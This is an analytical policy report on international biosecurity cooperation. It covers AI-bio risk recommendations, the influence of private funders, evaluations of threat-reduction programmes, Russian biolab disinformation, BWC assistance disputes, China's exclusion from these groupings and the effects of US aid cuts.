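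The group's work led to 20 recommendations to governments, which INHR published as *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). They cover both general-purpose and biological models, but only harms that could have a global impact. INHR wants governments to require regular safety tests of the most worrying capabilities and to have their own experts try to break the safeguards. It warns those experts not to confirm a danger by creating it in a laboratory. It also wants governments to consider when to limit the open release of risky models.

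Under other recommendations, each government would name an official contact on AI and biological safety whom other governments could call. Governments would also share information about threats and consider giving BWC parties a way to get scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. A contact would cost little and could be useful in an emergency, even between countries that disagree about almost everything else.

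Thirteen organisations endorsed the list alongside INHR, including St Petersburg State University, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, Johns Hopkins and Sentinel Bio. CNAS experts helped draft the list, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents. Individual participants may not agree with every point. Neither this list nor the NTI and CACDA statement binds any government, and it is hard to show that either has changed a government's policy.

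### Who sets the agenda?

The main objection to private funding is that a few rich donors can decide which biological threats get attention, without any public say. Mirror life shows how much influence they may have. Coefficient has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which held a conference on the subject with the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Tessa and Anemone report that a UNESCO bioethics committee had drafted a call for a moratorium by that October. By July 2026, the World Health Organization and a UN scientific board had published explanations of the risk, and the British government had promised to work on it. The fund reported these milestones itself, and scientists might have persuaded governments without its help. But private money seems to have put a hypothetical organism on official agendas quickly, while many countries still have no law against keeping anthrax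 without good reason.

Organizations in the field are also closely connected, so agreement among them can look broader than it is. Sentinel Bio funds policy work at NTI, has a member in NTI's Forum and works with CEPI. It also supports Johns Hopkins and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and all three endorsed INHR's list. When these bodies all recommend synthesis screening, a minister shouldn't treat them as wholly independent advisers. They may still be right, but CACDA's support is better evidence of wide agreement because it comes from outside this group.

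Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, and the OpenAI Foundation has given it $17.2 million. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection work and doesn't limit what SecureBio publishes. The team that tests models has its own leaders and budget. These precautions are sensible, but SecureBio's managers know that the organisation as a whole would still suffer if the foundation stopped funding it.

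NTI also won an OpenAI grant in August 2026, for a project on sharing information about AI-related biological threats across borders. The 14 winners share only $1 million in cash, but each can also receive up to $1 million in credits, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

Defenders of private funding can reply that it pays for early work that governments neglect, and there is some evidence for this. Coefficient began funding biosecurity about five years before COVID-19, whereas the Pentagon was still trying to cut its biological programme as the virus spread. Private donors also helped SecureBio show that metagenomic sequencing can detect unexpected pathogens. The US president's budget for 2026 then set aside $50 million for a "Biothreat Radar", and SecureBio published ideas on how to build it. By SecureBio's own account, a system that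 could protect a whole country would need far more than its current grants, so a government would eventually have to pay.

That defence works best for research, because a government can review the results and decide whether to use them, but it is less convincing for advocacy. Coefficient invites proposals to campaign for enforceable rules on DNA synthesis and for government stockpiles of respirators, so a private donor can help shape how public money and legal powers are used. Elected politicians still have to approve the laws, and Coefficient publishes many of its grants, which lets critics trace its influence. But the public has no way to correct the donor's priorities. No legislature can redirect Good Ventures' money, whereas Congress can overrule a president who asks for too little biosecurity money, as it did in the early 2020s.

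## Does capacity building reduce biological risk?

There is fairly good evidence that capacity building helps countries find and handle outbreaks, but much less that it prevents deliberate harm. Congress, Canada's foreign ministry and private donors all spend money to prevent thefts, leaks and attacks. These events are so rare that none may happen even if the money is wasted, so it is hard to tell whether the spending works.

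### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose that 50 countries each have a 1% chance per year of losing a dangerous pathogen to a thief. Over ten years we would expect about five thefts, or two or three if a programme halved the risk. But even if the programme achieved nothing, there would be two or fewer thefts about one time in eight by chance, so a donor would need decades of good records to tell whether it had worked.

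The imagined country with anthrax in an ordinary freezer also has no up-to-date list of its tubes, so nobody would notice if one went missing. Once donors pay for an inventory, staff may start to discover losses, and reported thefts could rise even as security improves. A programme can create some risk of its own, because new laboratories give more people access to dangerous pathogens and the skills to handle them.

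Threat reduction was easier to measure when it meant destroying weapons, because officials could count missiles and submarines. The Pentagon's biological programme at first counted the facilities it had built and equipped. In 2012 the US National Academy of Sciences advised it to measure what partner countries could do after working with the programme that they couldn't do before. *Global Health Security Capacity and Capability Measurement Framework* (Kharaishvili, Blake and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting system, which uses 24 measures, based on 170 indicators, to rate each country from one to five. The programme has reviewed the scores every year since 2017.

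These scores measure capability rather than risk reduction. A country can score three, a level called "demonstrated capability", for national rules it has drafted while it is still setting up a legal framework. The programme also considered tracking the number of suspected outbreaks of priority pathogens and the share that officials investigated, but rejected the idea because the data would be hard to collect and the measure might penalise countries with few outbreaks. Those objections are reasonable, but the measure would have shown whether people were using the skills the programme had paid for.

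Kharaishvili and colleagues report that most partner countries are making the expected progress and that some scores have fallen for political or other external reasons. Outsiders can't check this, because the programme doesn't publish its annual scores. All four authors worked for the US government or for contractors.

### The Chatham House evaluation

The Global Partnership engaged Chatham House for the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a whole, which was ready in February 2026. The evaluators mainly studied how members work together, including how they share information, set priorities, start projects and report results. They also reviewed, at a high level, 13 projects or groups of projects chosen to represent the thousands that members have run since 2002.

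According to the Global Partnership, they concluded that it had played "a decisive role in reducing the risks it was set up to address". They also thought it was the international body best placed to coordinate this kind of work. They praised its informality, its link with the G7 and its members' willingness to support practical projects for years, and thought its disappearance would leave a dangerous gap.

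The evaluators mostly criticized the members. Some treat the Partnership as a high priority, while others do little and may not attend meetings. A few countries provide much of the money and leadership, and the work relies on individual champions who might leave. Members no longer agree on one pressing problem, and outsiders tend to see the Partnership as a Western body. The evaluators made 17 recommendations on policy, membership and participation, public profile and operations. Members have promised to respond to each one, and France made work on the findings central to its governance plans, according to the Global Partnership's *Welcome statement from French presidency 2026* (2026).

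The claim of a "decisive role" is easier to accept for chemical weapons, where inspectors could count the tonnes destroyed, than for biology. The 13 projects were sampled from all the Partnership's work, including nuclear and chemical security, and the evaluators did not try to analyse the results of every project. The Partnership acknowledges that its precise impact has been hard to quantify.

The evaluation also wasn't fully independent. The Partnership commissioned it, and the Canadian and British threat reduction programmes funded it, according to Chatham House. Both countries are active donors, so criticism of passive members doesn't reflect badly on them. The comments about the Partnership's Western image and dependence on a few funders are less convenient for them, and therefore more credible.

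### Canada's evaluation of its own programme

Global Affairs Canada had the consulting firm Goss Gilroy evaluate six years of its threat reduction work, and the report came out in March 2025. The firm used contribution analysis, a method for cases where nobody can observe the final result directly. Evaluators list the steps by which a project should lead to its goal and look for evidence that each one happened. If the early steps happened and the reasoning linking the steps is sound, they infer that the programme probably contributed to the goal.

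The evaluators held 19 interviews with officials and outside experts, and another 84 for case studies of the programme's four main portfolios. They read up to ten project files in each portfolio, visited partners in Europe and Southeast Asia, and reviewed 12 international datasets. They were most confident in their findings about training, and less confident the closer a finding came to security.

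| Step | What the evaluators concluded |
|---|---|
| People gain skills, knowledge and equipment | Strong evidence that this is happening |
| They prevent, detect and respond to threats better | Happening in all the main portfolios |
| More countries join treaties and enforce them | Some evidence, but Canada's part is hard to confirm |
| The threat falls | Reasonable to expect, but hard to assess or to credit to Canada |

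In biology, for example, Canada paid for safe storage and trained people to use and maintain safety cabinets. The evaluators reasoned that this improves containment, which leaves fewer active samples that someone could turn into a weapon. Each step in this reasoning is plausible, but the evaluators warned that there was little documented evidence of results, because older projects didn't have to report them and most newer ones hadn't run for long enough.

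The sample was also small, with ten files for 114 biological projects, and the evaluators spoke to the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects. Many of the interviewees worked on projects that Canada pays for, so they had a reason to give favourable answers. The department's database recorded more than half of the projects by region rather than by country, which made it hard to tell what had changed in a particular country.

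The most useful findings may be about why projects fail. Some governments express support but never provide staff or money. Some courses copy what worked elsewhere without adapting it to local needs, or train people who are too senior to use the skills or about to change jobs. Some workshops are held once, with no follow-up. Donors could avoid many of these mistakes by sharing lessons, but the organisations that run the projects compete for the same grants. Global Affairs Canada's *Management Response and Action Plan (MRAP)* acknowledges that they may not want to share what they learn with each other.

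### The National Academies review

The Pentagon's biological programme sponsored a review by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The review, *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020), describes the programme as "highly effective", particularly given its very small share of the defence budget. It also describes international work of this kind as one of the most cost-effective ways to prevent harm.

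The committee's argument is largely about personal relationships. Scientists who have worked together for years are more likely to tell each other about a strange disease and to share samples in the first days of an outbreak. They may also hear about dangerous research that an inspector would miss. These benefits take a long time to develop, and the committee warned that spending more on contractors would not produce a proportional gain. It recommended that the programme employ more scientists of its own.

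The committee conceded that people can rarely predict what would go wrong if the programme stayed out of a country, and its summary contains no estimate of how far risk has fallen. The committee's main task was to propose a five-year strategy, so its praise is informed opinion rather than a test result. None of these evaluations was set up to compare countries that received help with similar countries that didn't, which would be the most direct way to measure the effect of that help.

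### Did better-prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

COVID-19 offered a better test, because it reached almost every country after evaluators had scored many of them. Researchers could compare those scores with infections and deaths. Most used scores from the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) or the Global Health Security Index.

Before the pandemic, researchers had linked higher JEE scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases, according to Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*. Early in the pandemic, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that neither the GHS Index nor the JEE score was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died from it. Most published tests of the index concluded that it had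 failed, according to Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. In several tests, countries with higher scores appeared to have more deaths.

Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's designers would have expected. One possible reason for the early result is that the virus reached well-connected countries first, before preparation could make much difference. The group of countries is small, but the results show that researchers could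 reach opposite conclusions by choosing different dates.

Differences in reporting are a bigger problem, because a country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and can look worse than a neighbour that hardly tests anyone. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that by the end of 2021 the world had reported only about 5% of infections and 39% of COVID-19 deaths. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%.

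They then replaced the reported figures with estimates of all infections and deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. They adjusted for national income and finally for age, because older people were far more likely to die. The table shows how each outcome, measured 300 days into a country's epidemic, differed when the country's preparedness score was 10% higher.

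| Outcome | Global Health Security Index | JEE |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 2% higher | 2% lower |
| Estimated infections | 9% lower | 16% lower |
| Reported deaths | 9% higher | 6% higher |
| Estimated deaths | 1% lower | 8% lower |
| Estimated deaths, adjusted for age | 10% lower | 15% lower |

The results for reported cases, reported deaths and unadjusted estimated deaths are small enough to be due to chance. The results for estimated infections are statistically clear. For age-adjusted deaths, the JEE result is also clear, and the index result is borderline. The early studies may therefore have missed a real benefit because they relied on official counts and didn't adjust for older populations in richer countries.

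This correction depends heavily on one institute's model. Ledesma and colleagues also used three sets of estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) to check whether countries with higher index scores recorded their deaths more completely. They found the link in the institute's estimates but not in those from WHO or The Economist. One team member worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index, and another, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped write it.

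*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Its main measure is excess deaths, which avoids most of the problem with testing. Countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was much weaker when advanced and emerging economies were considered separately. Advanced economies averaged 58 out of 100 on the index and emerging economies 47. The index may therefore largely measure wealth and effective government.

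The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. When Ledesma and colleagues split countries into four income groups, higher scores still went with fewer age-adjusted deaths in every group, but none of the four results was statistically significant. With fewer countries in each group, a modest benefit is easy to miss. Jang and colleagues had firmer death counts, but they had to leave out countries without complete monthly records, which tend to be the poorer countries that capacity building is meant for.

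Both teams found that detection mattered. Jang and colleagues could clearly link only two of the index's six parts to excess deaths in 2021. These were early detection and the "risk environment", which covers matters such as stable government and public trust. Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher JEE detection score was associated with 27% fewer age-adjusted deaths at 300 days. Donors can fund laboratories and surveillance more easily than they can make a government stable.

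Even a perfect correlation would not show that donors made the difference, since a country can raise its score with its own money. Global trends are also inconclusive. *A World on the Edge* (2026), from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, reports that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, but they might have been even worse without capacity building.

### Outbreaks in which donors' projects helped

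Individual outbreaks make it easier to trace the effect of a project. Before COVID-19, Canada had paid for training and supplies at three laboratories in Ghana so that they could test for infectious animal diseases. When the pandemic began, the country had one laboratory testing for COVID-19, and it couldn't keep up. The three laboratories Canada had supported already had suitable equipment and took on some of the tests, according to Global Affairs Canada. They got results to people sooner, though they didn't discover the virus.

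Another Canadian-funded project helped the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations set up a network of emergency operations centres. When the pandemic started, staff already knew each other and held regular video calls, so they could share information immediately. The network probably cost far less than a new laboratory.

The clearest case of faster detection comes from Thailand, where a laboratory funded by the Pentagon's programme was the first to find the coronavirus outside China. Thai scientists might have found it without that funding, perhaps a little later. The National Academies also credit earlier American work in Guinea with allowing a rapid response to Ebola in 2014. The epidemic in West Africa still lasted until 2016, so a rapid response in one country was not enough to contain it.

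Donors have more reason to publicise successes like these than failures. The slow recognition of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 counts as evidence too. A fairer test would include every outbreak in a group of countries and compare detection times in places with and without donor projects. The 7-1-7 measure that Ethiopia uses could supply the dates, if governments recorded them honestly and published the slow responses too.

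### Which gains would matter against a designed pathogen?

A designed pathogen is one altered or built to spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The National Academies noted in 2020 that competent molecular biologists could already build infectious pathogens from genetic sequence information alone. AI design tools may make it easier to work out which sequence to build.

Locks and inventories would help least. They can stop someone from stealing anthrax from a freezer, but not someone in another country from ordering DNA and assembling a virus. They would still hinder a less capable attacker who needed a living sample of a natural strain to modify.

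Many laboratory tests detect genetic sequences from known pathogens, so they might miss a new one. The Pentagon's programme concentrates on pathogens from an American government list, and its scores largely measure how well countries can detect them. In the scoring system that Kharaishvili and colleagues describe, the ability to adapt disease detection to new circumstances appears only at level five, the highest. A country could score a four and still struggle to identify an unfamiliar pathogen. Sequencing equipment like that in Rabat is more useful for identifying new pathogens, but a doctor first has to suspect something unusual and send a sample.

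Trained people and good reporting would probably help most. A nurse can report a cluster of strange pneumonia cases without knowing the cause, and epidemiologists can trace contacts before anyone has a test. COVID-19 is a partial guide, since the virus was new to every laboratory, and the research on preparedness scores suggests that detection saved lives. But a country gets a three in the Pentagon's system if its epidemiologists can analyse surveillance data every week, which could be too slow if an attacker has released a fast-spreading pathogen in several cities.

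Medical stockpiles are less dependable than physical protection. The National Academies warn that an attacker could modify a pathogen to resist existing drugs and vaccines. Respirators, clean air and isolation rooms would still protect people from an airborne pathogen because they keep it out of people's lungs.

The value of new laws depends on how parliaments write them. A law that bans only the possession of listed pathogens may not cover an organism that didn't exist when officials wrote the list. A law based on purpose, like the BWC's ban, would cover it, though prosecutors would have to prove intent.

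Most of these gains help only after people fall ill. Training laboratory staff in poorer countries does little to stop someone elsewhere from making a designed pathogen.

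## Why do some governments distrust these groupings?

When the Pentagon pays for a laboratory that stores anthrax, a hostile government can easily describe it as a weapons plant, and Russia has done so for more than a decade. Many developing countries complain instead that donors decide what help they get. Some also worry that groups of allies draw money and attention away from the treaties, which are open to every state.

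### Russia's claims about American-funded laboratories

Russia began accusing the Lugar Center in Georgia of weapons work in 2009, two years before the laboratory opened, according to *Diplomacy disrupted*, a study of Russian disinformation at a BWC conference. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia stepped up similar claims about Ukrainian laboratories. It cited documents that it said came from captured laboratories, as Zanders (2023) describes in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. China supported these claims. A Chinese spokesman said the invasion had "uncovered the secret of the U.S. labs in Ukraine", according to Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026).

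The story is partly true, in that the Pentagon did sign an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry in 2005. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites it as the legal basis for American-funded projects there. But the agreement was not secret. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American and Ukrainian governments say the work supports public health and that they have documented it publicly for years.

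Article V of the BWC lets parties consult one another about problems with the treaty. In June 2022 Russia used it to request a formal meeting of all the parties. That had happened only once before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing insects to attack its crops. The new meeting took place in private in Geneva, mostly from 5 to 9 September. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia concentrated on four things:

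- an American patent that, in Russia's view, could have uses in biological warfare
- pathogen collections in Ukrainian laboratories that, Russia said, had little to do with the main diseases in Ukraine
- a Turkish drone with a system that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the Pentagon's biological programme

None of these shows that anyone made a weapon. A patent doesn't prove that its owner built anything, and laboratories keep strains of rare diseases to help identify those diseases. A drone that sprays liquid is dangerous only if someone has produced an agent to put in it. The BWC's ban depends on purpose, so Russia needed evidence of intent.

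Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. Lentzos read their statements and working papers and sorted their positions as follows.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the BWC | 1 (Russia) |
| Made no such accusation, but thought there were questions to answer | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and the right to consult, without taking sides | 12 |
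| Took no public position | 25 |
| Denied the allegations against them | 2 (United States and Ukraine) |

The eight were Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. China went furthest, submitting its own list of questions and backing further action. Iran was so lukewarm that it stayed out of a joint statement by Russia and the other seven. Of the 42 states that issued rejections, 35 shared a single European Union statement, so the rejections did not come from 42 separate investigations. Iraq and Jordan were among the silent states, although a week earlier they had joined the United States in a statement praising threat reduction work. They may have believed the Americans but not wanted to argue with Russia in front of others.

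The parties could not agree on a conclusion, according to the report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022). In October Russia took its complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI, the first party to do so. Its 310-page dossier repeated what it had told the parties in September. Its draft resolution called for a commission of all 15 Council members to report by 30 November, but did not explain how the commission would gather evidence or who would chair it. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*).

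Lentzos concludes from the published explanations that 13 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. That may overstate their agreement, because only eight explanations were available. Members had also differed six days before the vote, when Gabon called for an investigation while Ghana, India and Kenya avoided taking sides.

Russia failed to make its case, but no independent inspector cleared the laboratories either. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), UN officials repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and several members cited this as a reason not to investigate. The officials also said the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to find out whether one existed. The United States could have vetoed any investigation. Governments therefore had to judge the claims partly by whom they already trusted.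 The 12 states that took no side, and some others, argued that a verification system would settle such questions better. Georgia had tried a modest substitute in 2018 by showing visitors from 17 countries around the Lugar Center.

### Help from Washington

Russia's story got unexpected support in June 2026 from Tulsi Gabbard, who was about to leave her post as US director of national intelligence. Her office (ODNI) said that the United States had funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries and that powerful people had hidden this from the public. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) alleges that some of the laboratories did gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) with little oversight, but it does not allege weapons work.

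The evidence for the allegations was thin. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from a university biodefence programme, describes it as four slides, including a draft memo and a badly inaccurate map. According to the newsletter, two of the slides came from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied the allegations, and Russian state media promoted them.

Donors now find it harder to dismiss the subject as Russian propaganda. An African health minister who accepts an American-funded laboratory may have to explain to parliament why the head of American intelligence called such funding a cover-up. It would help if donors published far more about their projects, though they can't publish everything, because a thief could use a list of poorly guarded pathogen collections.

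### The disinformation study in eight African countries

In 2026 the Global Partnership published a summary of a study of Russian claims aimed at audiences in the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nigeria and South Africa. Researchers reviewed more than 200 sources, including news reports, broadcasts and social media posts. The most common claims were that Western governments ran secret biological laboratories and that foreign partners were using covert biological work to undermine national sovereignty. Other claims described invented disease outbreaks and weapons programmes that had supposedly moved from Ukraine to Africa.

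Nigeria was the main target of stories about Western biological work, followed by Kenya and South Africa. Many of the stories started in Russian-language state or proxy media and were then adapted for readers of English and French. They were less common in countries such as Mali and Libya, where Russian soldiers or paramilitaries were already present. The researchers infer that Russia uses the stories to gain influence and needs them less once it has forces in a country.

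The Partnership credits the study to its Countering WMD Disinformation Initiative, which members agreed in Nagasaki in November 2023 to set up and which Canada funds. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, King's College London and the Open Nuclear Network carried out the pilot phase, according to the Partnership's *Countering WMD Disinformation*. Members renewed the initiative in 2025 and widened it beyond the war in Ukraine, according to the Partnership's *Countering WMD Disinformation Initiative*.

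The commercial firm Fenix Insight seems to have done at least part of the research. Its *Russian Allegations of Chemical and Biological Activities in Selected African Countries* covers the same eight countries and reaches the same main finding from 237 sources, dating from February 2022 to November 2025. The Partnership's summary doesn't mention the firm, so its involvement is an inference from these similarities.

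The finding about Russian forces is plausible but rests on few countries. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa have large English-language media, so researchers would probably find more stories of any kind there than in Mali. Fenix Insight also lists Côte d'Ivoire among the countries with a confirmed Russian military or paramilitary presence, which is surprising for a state that has long been close to France. In Mali, the accusations mostly changed rather than disappeared, from stories about Western laboratories to claims that Ukraine was supplying chemical weapons to armed groups.

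A count of claims can't show how many people believed them or whether any government turned down a project because of them. The donors behind the study are also the targets of the claims, so they have an interest in describing criticism as Russian, and some of it has other origins. Fenix Insight observes that the stories exploit older concerns about sovereignty and foreign intervention, which people can hold without reading Russian media.

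### Assistance as a gift or a right

Article X of the BWC gives developing countries a legal argument for more control over assistance. It requires parties to share equipment and knowledge, and gives them "the right to participate in" that exchange. Parties in a position to help must also cooperate in developing and applying biology, and the treaty must not hamper other parties' economic or technological development. Many developing countries read this as a bargain in which they gave up biological weapons and richer states promised to share biotechnology. On that reading, richer states owe them assistance, and donors shouldn't be free to choose who gets it.

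The Soviet Union's allies first proposed the language on assistance in 1971, and non-aligned countries then strengthened it, according to Shearer and colleagues. Few countries opposed it at the time, partly because it gave those that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join. Countries argued about it later because the text doesn't say how much help is enough or who should judge. During the protocol negotiations that collapsed in 2001, developing countries wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor assistance. Other parties objected to letting the committee prescribe new measures or assess countries' compliance.

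Today Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often lead the complaints, arguing that American sanctions and export controls violate Article X by blocking medical and scientific supplies. Others complain that donors provide too little or don't share newer biotechnology. The donors reply that they run many projects and don't restrict legitimate trade, but they could document this better. By 2024, only 12 countries and the EU had described their Article X work under a reporting system that dates from 2011. They had submitted 39 reports, and the Global Partnership had also reported.

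Much of the disagreement is about what the help is for. Successive BWC review conferences have called for more capacity to make vaccines and drugs, but the Partnership's members mostly offer surveillance, training and secure storage because they aim to reduce threats. The government of the imagined country with anthrax in an ordinary freezer may have wanted a vaccine plant, though it might gladly accept a lock and an inventory.

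Donors can answer that recipients now help make the plans, and in Africa that is partly true. Africa CDC helped start the Africa initiative and helps run its surveillance partnership. It and the donor governments jointly announced the partnership's expansion in May 2025, according to the Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative latest news*. As an African Union agency, it can speak with more authority than one laboratory director when telling donors that a course is unnecessary.

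The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a less direct role. Its members submitted a joint proposal in 2023 for a new BWC mechanism to organise assistance, and one of them, the Philippines, has led the talks on it with Canada. This gives Southeast Asian governments influence over the treaty's future arrangements, but it does not show that ASEAN plans the Partnership's current projects.

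Even Africa CDC can't decide how donors spend their money. The Global Partnership's *Principles & Guidelines* call for projects "based on GP member priorities", and no African country is a member. None of the disinformation initiative's eight original steering group members was African, although the initiative later studied African audiences. Officials from the seven surveillance countries met in Johannesburg in April 2026, and the priorities they agreed on included aligning donors' investment with integrated biosecurity priorities, which suggests that this investment is often misaligned. The EU's CBRN centres give recipients more control, because partner countries propose the projects.

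Donors have a reasonable case for keeping the final say, since their parliaments must account for the money. But a plan that Africa CDC helps write, and that Canada can decline to fund, is still a form of charity, so it doesn't meet the demand for assistance as a right.

### Do clubs of allies weaken the treaties?

A government that can get what it wants from 30 like-minded partners has less reason to spend years negotiating with the BWC's 189 parties. The Pentagon's biological programme alone already has far more money than the BWC's small support unit. If donors put their best people and most of their funds into their own forum, the treaty may stay weak, which would give them a reason to keep avoiding it.

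The Global Partnership's stated aims, however, include supporting the treaties and helping to "strengthen the institutions designed to implement these instruments". Its members have provided some funding for this, including the EU's grants for BWC work and the UNODA project that paid for the workshop in Comoros.

This funding is small compared with what members spend on their own projects. Most of it pays for particular activities, and it doesn't give the BWC a larger permanent staff under its parties' joint control. A donor can stop paying when a project ends. In this respect, members support the treaty's work more than they strengthen its institutions.

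If the Partnership closed, its money would not necessarily go to the BWC, because the treaty has no assistance fund to receive it and creating one requires consensus. In 2024 Canada and the Philippines proposed a mechanism with a 20-member steering group, a voluntary trust fund and extra staff for the BWC's support unit. All parties could have overseen it through an annual meeting. The chair of the talks wanted a special conference in 2025 to adopt it, along with a mechanism for scientific advice.

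CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that Russia blocked the plan on the second-to-last evening of the December 2024 session by interpreting the group's mandate in a way that supporters of the conference rejected. Thirty-nine countries then sponsored a paper defending the conference. They included every G7 member except the United Kingdom, so those six had not lost interest in the treaty. But almost all the sponsors were European countries or other American allies, and very few were developing countries. In August 2026 the working group again ended a session with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

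The same people often work in both the BWC talks and the Global Partnership. Trevor Smith, a Canadian official, has helped lead the BWC talks on assistance and is also a contact for the Partnership's disinformation initiative. The treaty gains from his experience of running projects, but small foreign ministries have few such specialists to share between the two.

Potential donors and recipients also want different things from the proposed mechanism, with donors seeking practical results and recipients seeking easier access to funding. Some donors may ask recipients to pay part of a project's cost so that recipients feel responsible for it, but poorer governments could find it difficult to pay. CBW Events suggests judging the mechanism partly by whether it attracts additional money. If members only moved existing grants into a BWC fund, recipients would gain more say without receiving more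 help.

### What it costs to leave China out

China's absence from the Global Partnership makes little practical difference to a project to lock up pathogens in Kenya. It matters more for AI, because Chinese companies produce leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company releases such a model, it can't reliably take it back or stop users from removing the safeguards. Outsiders who want stronger biological safeguards therefore need to reach the developer, or its government, before release. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Partnership, so their members can't do that through their own meetings.

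Members of the Global Partnership could agree on how to test AI models for biological risk, but a user in one of their countries could still download a Chinese model that nobody had tested that way. Companies in member countries might also resist costly safeguards if their Chinese competitors didn't have to adopt them. And if a Chinese laboratory discovered that a model gave dangerous help, members would have no regular Chinese contact in the Partnership to tell them about it.

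Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in cooperating because open-source AI models that pose biological risks endanger everyone, whoever released them. He wants the United States to watch online forums for signs of collaboration on dangerous models, and to remain willing to exchange intelligence about them with China. He also proposes common standards for screening the private development of harmful biological agents, which allies would adopt and China would be invited to support. Starting with allies is easier for Washington, but Beijing may see the result as another set of Western rules it had no part in writing. China's complaints about American laboratories suggest it would be suspicious from the start.

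Admitting China to the Partnership would have drawbacks too. Members share proposals that reveal weaknesses in other countries' laboratories, and China publicly supported Russia's questions about projects of this kind. Members launched the disinformation initiative by consensus, which would probably have been impossible if China had been a member. The Partnership can act quickly partly because its members agree about who the threats are.

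The BWC, unlike any G7-led club, has China as a full party, so diplomats can raise AI with Chinese officials there directly, though Russia or any other party can block a decision. Outside the treaty, unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have produced shared recommendations, but the experts can't commit a government or a company to follow them.

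## What happens when a major donor pulls back?

Neither the Global Partnership nor the GHSA charges its members dues, so a government that stops paying for projects breaks no rule and owes nothing. Their funding therefore depends on political decisions in a few countries. The United States, the largest donor, has changed its policy sharply since January 2025, and several European governments have also cut aid in that period.

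### What the United States has changed

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO leads the evaluations that the GHSA relies on and helps carry out the Health Security Partnership in Africa. It has cut its 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to One Health Trust's *World Health Day in an Age of Retreat*. WHO attributes the cut to falling investment everywhere, so the American exit is only part of the reason.

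A second order on the same day froze most foreign aid. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced he was cancelling 83% of the programmes of USAID, the government's main aid agency. On 1 July USAID stopped running aid programmes, and the State Department took over those that remained. USAID had paid for disease surveillance, laboratories and outbreak response in dozens of countries, though securing pathogens was never a large part of its work.

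The State Department's America First Global Health Strategy, published in September 2025, replaces much of the old system with agreements between the United States and individual governments. Kenya signed the first that December. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. These agreements cover outbreak surveillance as well as HIV and malaria. But Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* reports that recipient countries plan to raise more money but have committed little to keep current programmes going. Agreements with single countries are also a poor way to fund regional laboratories and networks, because no one government has much reason to include their costs.

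In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more international organisations. The list included the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, a sister body of the ISTC, but not the GHSA or the Global Partnership.

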